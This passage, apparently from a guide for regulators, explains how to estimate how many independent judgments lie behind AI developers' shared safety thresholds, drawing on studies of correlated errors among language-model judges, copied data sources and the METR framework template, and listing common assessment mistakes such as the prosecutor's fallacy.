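Researchers can measure the correlation between judges' errors where they know the right answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) had 21 configurations of language models judge product labels in online shops, and found an average correlation of 0.36 between their errors. At that level, the 21 configurations are equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. On two other sets of judging tasks, *RoPoLL* (2026) found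 correlations of 0.49 between models, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of about two independent judges.

These figures can't be carried over to companies, but they are a reason to look at what the developers share, such as advisers, former colleagues and studies, and then try several values of $r$. With six developers, any value from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves between one and two effective judgments, so an official may not need a precise value. As $r$ rises from 0 to 0.2, the number falls from six to three, so more information about $r$ is worth seeking in that range.

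### Weight, correctness and usefulness

A copied threshold adds little evidence, but it can still be right. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) found eleven financial websites that all took their data from one company, Financial Content. The data were 92% accurate, but the copies still distorted the count. Keeping only one site from each group of copies raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 90.8% to 92.3%.

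Likewise, the origin of NAVER's old testing rule doesn't affect whether testing at every sixfold rise is often enough. Rejecting the rule because it was copied would be as large a mistake for an official as accepting it because two companies had it.

A shared threshold can also be useful for reasons unrelated to evidence. If every company uses the same definition of a novice and the same baseline year, outside auditors can compare the companies' results, and no company gains customers by choosing an easier test. A common minimum also stops an attacker from switching to the company with the weakest rule.

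METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain template, so any developer may copy its language. METR based it mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on its own summary of existing frameworks. A company with two people working on safety will probably write a better framework with the template than without it. But if ten companies fill it in, an official will receive ten comparable documents that may represent only one judgment, which itself came partly from earlier frameworks.

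A regulator can adopt a common threshold to make comparison easier, as long as it gives that as the reason. It should separately state what evidence supports the level and set a date to review it, because companies have less reason to question a threshold once everyone uses it.

### Common mistakes

An official who reads someone else's assessment can usually find the mistakes from how it is written.

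| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting one borrowed sentence several times | The number, the unit and the phrase from the same rule each have a full ratio |
| Judging the whole framework at once | One verdict covers testing, biology and cyberattacks |
| Leaving out a common source | The probabilities of copying and separate work add up to 100% |
| Scoring only matches | No ratio is below 1 |
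| Forgetting the search | The assessor doesn't report how many pairs and features they compared |
| Choosing inputs to fit the answer | Each input has one value, with no range and no reason for it |
| Treating honest work as independent work | The effective number equals the number of companies |
| Rejecting a threshold for being copied | The recommendation to drop it contains no argument about the risk |

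An assessor might also find that two independent developers would share certain numbers only 4% of the time, and wrongly conclude that there is a 96% chance of copying. This mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is harder to notice because the reasoning sounds natural. It confuses the chance of a match if the developers worked separately with the chance that they worked separately given the match. In the earlier NAVER calculation, which started from a 10% chance of copying, a match of this kind still had a 31% chance of being a coincidence.
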